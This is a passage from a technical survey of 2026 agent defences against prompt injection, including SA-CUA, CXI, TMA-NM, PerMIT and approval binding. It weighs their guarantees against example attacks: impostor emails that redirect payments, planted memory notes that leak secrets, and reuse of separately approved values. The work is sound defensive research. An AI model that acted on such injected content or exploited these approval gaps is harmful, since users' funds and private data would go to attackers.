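The endorsed bit would not have prevented these two payments. It stops a second endorsement in a chain, but paying a bill from a file needs only one endorsement, which the model wrote into the plan before the agent read the file. A fixed list of account numbers would have blocked both payments, because the attacker's number would not have been on it and so would have stayed untrusted. But the agent can't know in advance which account number a bill will contain, so the list would also block the genuine payments the task calls for.

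Garby and colleagues conclude that only the user's delegation, in the original request to pay the bill in that file, justifies such an endorsement. The formal rules can ensure that the agent acts on this decision only under trusted control, but they can't determine whether the file deserved the user's trust.

A delegation is clearest when the user names the source. In the supplier case, the user asked the assistant to answer "the supplier's email" without saying which message that was or whether its text could change the address. A planning model might endorse whatever address it finds in the inbox, and LLMbda doesn't prevent a planner from endorsing too freely. Garby and colleagues describe endorsement as a programmable form of user confirmation, but in Randori the planning model decides what the user meant to delegate and never asks the user.

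Before it opens the inbox, the assistant could ask, "May an address in the supplier's email decide where I send the balance?" No email could influence that question, and if the user said no, the balance would go to the address on file. A "yes" would give the plan's endorsement a clear basis, but the attacker posing as the supplier could still provide the address.

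## 2026: designs that limit what untrusted data can put up for approval

When nobody can list the acceptable values in advance, an agent can still compare an untrusted value with evidence that the attacker did not write. Several designs from 2026 do this. Others limit the effects the value can have after the user approves it.

### Checking a value without asking the user

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, from October 2026, presents SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The software blacks out the planning model's screenshot except for parts it has grounds to trust, such as an application's own menus. A quarantined model receives the full screenshot and answers the planner's queries. Each answer must have a set type, such as a date or a package name, and reaches the planner as a hidden variable. An endorsement is required before the planner can read the variable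 or use it in a consequential action.

To endorse a value, a component that has not seen it works out what it should be, using trusted sources only. A fixed rule then compares the two without asking a language model to judge. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor:

1. The quarantined model reads the post and returns a package name, which the planner can't see.
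2. The planner lists five packages that it already knows would do the job. Alternatively, a model that has seen neither the post nor the name answers from memory.
3. The software checks whether the hidden name matches an expected one.
4. If it matches, the name becomes trusted and the planner can use it in the install command. Otherwise it stays hidden.

With the planner's list, someone who edits the post can only choose among five packages the planner would have accepted anyway, or make the check fail. Looking the name up in PyPI, Python's public package index, would not limit them this way, because anyone can register a name there.

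One test closely resembles the supplier case. The user asks the agent to reply to a colleague and attach a sales report. The inbox holds a message from the colleague and a newer one from a lookalike address. SA-CUA gets the colleague's address from the user's contact book and reveals only the message from that address. In the published example, SA-CUA sent the report to the colleague, while an unprotected agent sent it to the impostor.

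Qualified robustness doesn't require anyone to check an endorsed address, but SA-CUA makes such a check part of most endorsements. The exceptions are values that the user deliberately left open, such as a version number, which may only need to have the right form.

SA-CUA's developers treat GitHub, where anyone can publish code, as a trusted authority because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. They acknowledge that attackers could in principle manipulate it. They also trust what the planning model learned in training. An attacker who can influence either source can also influence the expected value.

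### What SA-CUA completed and what it lost

The tests compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues adapted for computer use. These are the percentages with Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack separate from the task (42 tasks) | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
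| Attack posing as a step of the task (65) | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Attack replacing a value the task needs (78) | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Desktop tasks without attacks (36) | none made | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Website tasks without attacks (99) | none made | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA. A second planning model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave a similar picture.

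When there were no attacks, SA-CUA completed only a little over half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some tasks depend on a value that appears only in untrusted content. In one, the user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to a shop using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. SA-CUA can't make the payment because it has nothing to compare the number with. A genuine bill from a new supplier would cause the same problem.

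The endorsement checks may also have contributed less to security than these results suggest. SA-CUA's developers tested a version without endorsement or restrictions on clicking, in which the planner could read typed answers directly. Attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of the tasks where the attack posed as a step and 3.8% of those where it replaced a value. Hiding the attacker's full text from the planner probably provided most of the protection.

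The gap between SA-CUA and CaMeL-CUA also reflects factors other than endorsement. CaMeL-CUA often failed for practical reasons, such as trying to click a link that wasn't clickable, and SA-CUA's developers designed its checks around the kinds of task in the tests.

Replaced values can still fool a strong model that has no such check. In a trial of ten difficult tasks, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack with its normal safeguards on. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending the sales report to a lookalike of the colleague.

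### What happens when a check fails

An attacker can make a check fail by putting a wrong value where the agent expects the right one. The planner learns of the failure and may change course, so the attacker still has some influence. SA-CUA's developers argue in their criticism of earlier designs that one bit can be enough to steer a planner.

After a failure, SA-CUA's planner can try another trusted source or give up, but it never asks the user to approve the value. SA-CUA asks the user a question only before the task starts, if the request is too vague, such as "follow the instructions on screen", and needs to be more specific. No email can influence this question. The tests don't show how well users would answer, because the software supplied the clearer request itself.

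A commercial product might well ask the user to approve an address that isn't on the supplier list, since the supplier may have moved. Such a request arises because a rule was broken, and the 2017 typing rules don't allow requests of that kind. Addresses on the list go through without a question, so the user sees only addresses that no trusted source supports. Some will be genuine changes and others attacks, and the dialog may look the same for both.

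The product could put the expected value in the question instead: "The email gives an address that isn't on file. Send the balance to the address on file?" An attacker could trigger this question but could not put an address into it. Even if the user always said yes, the attacker would not receive the balance. A supplier that had actually moved would have to update the company's records some other way, for instance through a call to a known number.

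SA-CUA does not guarantee confidentiality. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* gives the example of an agent that discloses private information in a public post. A check against a secret can also leak information about it. Suppose the assistant acknowledges an email only if the amount in it matches the company's ledger. An outsider could test guesses at the balance by watching for acknowledgements. Under NMIF, the program would have to declassify the result of the comparison explicitly, as the password checker does. SA-CUA has no secrecy labels, so it does not mark the acknowledgement as a release.

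### Permission for one field at a time

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, from July 2026, checks each part of a proposed action separately. Its example is the log of an automated software test, which outsiders may be able to influence. An agent may use the log to identify which file failed, but the log must not determine which tool the agent uses, mark a change as approved, or cause a second write to the system.

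The design, called CXI, uses the typed releases described earlier, which each give a value authority in only one field. In the supplier case, an account number released for a note in the company's records could not be used as the recipient of a payment. The words "approved by finance" in an email could not fill an approval field, because that field accepts only a reference to a real approval in trusted records.

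CXI applies a similar rule to the decision to act:

untrusted text ↛ call, unless untrusted text → authorised release → call.

If an outsider's text led the model to choose a tool, CXI treats the choice as untrusted, even when the tool's name comes from a trusted list. The pc label does the same job in a programming language. CXI's rule would stop an injected message from triggering even a harmlessly worded thank-you note, provided the software keeps a complete record of what influenced the call. CXI rejects a call if that record is missing or ambiguous.

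A typed release is only as strict as its policy. If the policy accepts any address on the supplier list, an attacker may be able to redirect a reply meant for one supplier to another. SA-CUA's check is narrower here because it looks for the address of the particular supplier in the request. CXI concerns authority to act, so a separate policy must specify which secrets a permitted email may contain.

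In 400 trials on code repositories, CXI's evaluation found no unauthorised field, effect or call. The agent safely completed 231 of the tasks.

### Memory that outlives a conversation

An agent with long-term memory may save an attacker's text in one conversation and act on it weeks later. By then the agent may have rewritten the text as its own note, so neither the user nor the software can easily trace where it came from.

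Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, presents a design called TMA-NM that records the origin of each item when the agent saves it. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item remains untrusted. This includes summaries of the item and the output of a trusted tool that received it as input. Before a consequential action, TMA-NM looks at the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient of a payment:

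1. If no untrusted memory item led to the value, the action goes ahead.
2. If one did, at least two independent trusted sources must support the value. Two services run by the same company count as one.
3. If too few sources support it, the user has to authorise the action.

Planted notes don't count as support even when several of them agree, because none of them is trusted. On a benchmark with eight language models, an undefended agent carried out 84% of the attacks that used a planted item directly and 68% of those that disguised its origin. No attack of either kind succeeded against TMA-NM.

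TMA-NM completed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. The benchmark's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES did as badly as no defence, but it treated stored memory as clean, so the result is weak evidence about versions of those systems that save their labels.

### Does TMA-NM meet the 2017 conditions?

Louck describes TMA-NM as an instance of nonmalleable information flow for agent memory that provides robust declassification and transparent endorsement. But the terms have different meanings in the two papers:

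| Term | Cecchetti and colleagues | Louck |
|---|---|---|
| Robust declassification | changing untrusted data doesn't help an attacker learn secrets | an attacker who controls only untrusted data cannot cause a downgrade |
| Transparent endorsement | whoever supplied the data could read it | only someone trusted on the data may endorse it, so the data cannot vouch for itself |
| Malleability | an attacker can change untrusted data as a function of data the attacker can't read | an attacker can raise an item's authority without consent |

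TMA-NM's formal model has an order of trust but no secrecy labels. Raising an item's authority is therefore an endorsement, and the model has no declassification for the 2017 condition to apply to. The model also doesn't include who can read an item, so it can't be used to check whether an endorsement is transparent.

Louck's definition of malleability compares one item's authority before and after a change. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that a defence gives item *x*, and let *τ* be any series of changes an attacker can make. The defence is nonmalleable if *D*(*τ*(*x*)) is never higher than *D*(*x*). This requirement is useful for tracking origins, but it doesn't compare four runs or consider what an attacker learns.

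For example, suppose a dishonest supplier once emailed the assistant an instruction to include the cash position whenever it reports the balance, and the assistant saved this as a note. The user later asks the assistant to send the supplier the balance. Two trusted sources confirm the supplier's address, so the recipient passes TMA-NM's check. But if the assistant follows the note, the supplier also receives the cash position.

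A harmless note would not have had this effect, so the system fails the four-run test for robust declassification. Requiring two sources for the figure as well wouldn't help, because the ledger and the bank could both confirm that the cash position is correct, but not that the supplier is allowed to have it.

TMA-NM aims for a guarantee closer to robust endorsement, since untrusted items cannot supply the evidence for their own promotion. Even so, the check applies to the value and may miss an influence on the decision to act. For example, a stored instruction could cause an unwanted payment to a genuine supplier whose account number came from trusted records.

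Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every reachable state of a small system, to verify that no untrusted item leads to a consequential action without either sufficient support or the user's authorisation. The system had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and Louck gives a partly mechanical argument for larger ones. But the property makes an exception for actions the user authorises. An attacker can still cause a request to pay an account number that has no trusted support, and the property allows the payment if the user agrees.

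### PerMIT and the text that reaches the user

PerMIT, an October 2026 design for agent memory by Jiang and colleagues, prevents the planning model from reading untrusted memory. The planning model instead sends a search to a quarantined model and receives a *handle*, which refers to the result without showing any of it.

In the PerMIT example, the user saves a dentist's name and number, and the agent then searches the web and stores a page containing a planted instruction. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a sister, whose address the user types. The planner gets a handle that should refer to the number and calls the email tool. PerMIT then shows the user the exact text behind the handle, where it came from and the user's original request. The user can accept if the text is the number and refuse if it is the planted instruction.

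The planner receives the same handle whether the search finds the right number, the attacker's text or nothing. The contents of untrusted memory therefore can't affect which tool the planner calls at this point. They can affect only the value in the request, which is a much tighter limit than TMA-NM gives.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface. The first states that any value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that the user endorsed for that tool. The second compares two runs *ρ₁* and *ρ₂* that start with the same trusted information and have the same typed inputs and random choices. Their untrusted memories may differ. If DT is everything the user sees and decides, and Beh is everything the planner does, then

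DT(*ρ₁*) = DT(*ρ₂*) implies Beh(*ρ₁*) = Beh(*ρ₂*).

In PerMIT, untrusted memory, including hidden text, can influence the planner only by changing what the user sees or decides. This brings PerMIT close to the endorsed-request reading. NMIF uses a similar idea when it compares attackers who have supplied the same endorsed values.

But the second theorem does not cover runs with different displays. If one memory contains the supplier's address and the other contains the attacker's, the user sees different requests, and the theorem allows the agent to act differently. The user still has to recognise the wrong address. The user may also accept text for the planner to read, rather than for a tool to use. An instruction in that text can then influence later requests, as it can when a Prudentia user endorses a whole email.

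### What PerMIT assumes about a "yes"

The first theorem assumes that a user who accepts authorises the exact text on the screen for the named tool. It does not require the user to have read the text or wanted this use of it. If a distracted user accepts the attacker's address, the theorem still holds, because the user has endorsed that address. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that trust in PerMIT means authorisation and a known origin, not correctness.

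An attentive user may also authorise more than they intended. An endorsement in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the time or the other arguments of the call. The user could accept two harmless requests:

1. The attacker sends a friendly message, and the user accepts the attacker's address so that the assistant can send thanks.
2. The user accepts the balance so that the assistant can email it to the real supplier.

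The email tool may now receive both values without the user being asked again. If the planner later combines them by mistake, the balance goes to the attacker even though the user never approved that email. Jiang and colleagues say they still need to test attacks that combine approved items after a delay.

PerMIT's handling of secrets has another gap, because its quarantined model searches private documents and the attacker's text in the same memory. The model could follow an injected instruction to choose between two polite phrases according to the company's cash position. The user would accept whichever phrase appeared, since both look innocent, and the attacker could infer the cash position from the choice. This is mauling, which transparent endorsement would forbid but the second theorem allows because the two phrases produce different displays.

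Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on memory. With an approver that accepted everything, attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of trials, depending on the agent's model. With some other types of memory and no defence, they succeeded in up to 80%. So PerMIT's interface prevented most attacks without relying on the approver's judgement.

No attack succeeded when language models acted as approvers. When the approver was the agent's own model, it wrongly refused 9% to 14% of harmless requests across the four main models. The tests did not measure how carefully people would read the requests.

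PerMIT can also share approvals between users. Once enough users have endorsed an item for a tool, later users can use it with that tool without an approval request. In a test with communities of agents, the threshold was ten, and none of 12 planted injections reached it. Sharing reduces the number of approval requests, but it makes later users depend on the judgment of strangers, who may have approved a value for a different purpose.

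### Binding approval to the exact action

Even a careful user can't prevent a leak if the dialog shows one action and the agent performs another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala et al., October 2026) addresses this problem with trusted rendering and effect binding. Trusted rendering means that trusted software describes the proposed action, so the model can't misdescribe it. Effect binding limits the approval to the effect the user saw.

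*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (CXI) shows why an approval may need to cover an effect as well as text, since the same command can do different things if the files it works on have changed. CXI puts the proposed action into a standard form called an action manifest, and ties permission for each field, the effect and the call itself to that manifest. The software uses up the permission to call just before the action runs, so a permission for one action can't be used for another.

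Other designs bind approvals more loosely or more tightly:

| Design | What an approval covers | Can the agent reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| PerMIT | one value for one tool | yes |
| TMA-NM | the tool, value and amount of one action | no |
| Agent libOS | one payload and one destination | no |

The one-shot release in Agent libOS would prevent the problem that arises from two harmless requests. If the user approved sending thanks to the attacker's address and sending the balance to the supplier, neither approval would permit sending the balance to the attacker's address. However, the user has to answer again the next time, even if nothing has changed.

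The trusted-user reading depends on this kind of binding, because even a user who refuses every bad request is safe only if the action that runs is the one shown on the screen.

But an exact description doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the action. In the supplier case, trusted software could accurately display "Send 48,200 euros as the balance owed to this address", followed by the attacker's address. If the user approved it, Agent libOS would send exactly that message once. The system still fails the four-run test for any user who approves.

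A faithful display may also have to include text the attacker wrote. PerMIT separates facts the software can verify, such as the fact that a value came from a tool, from unverified details supplied by the source. This should make it harder for an attacker's description to pass as the software's own, but it doesn't establish whether the address belongs to the supplier.

Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers, so their results don't establish how well people would do. Models don't tire of dialogs as people do, and they may notice different details. A model that reads an attacker's text in a request is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

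A designer could limit which requests arise by extending CXI's rule for calls to cover the approval dialog, so that showing a request would need its own authority. An email could then raise a question only if the user or a policy had already allowed emails of that kind to do so. If the user had said, "Ask me if the supplier disputes the balance", a dispute could produce a question about the balance, but an injected request for the cash position would not be shown. The supplier could still invent a dispute to make the permitted question appear.
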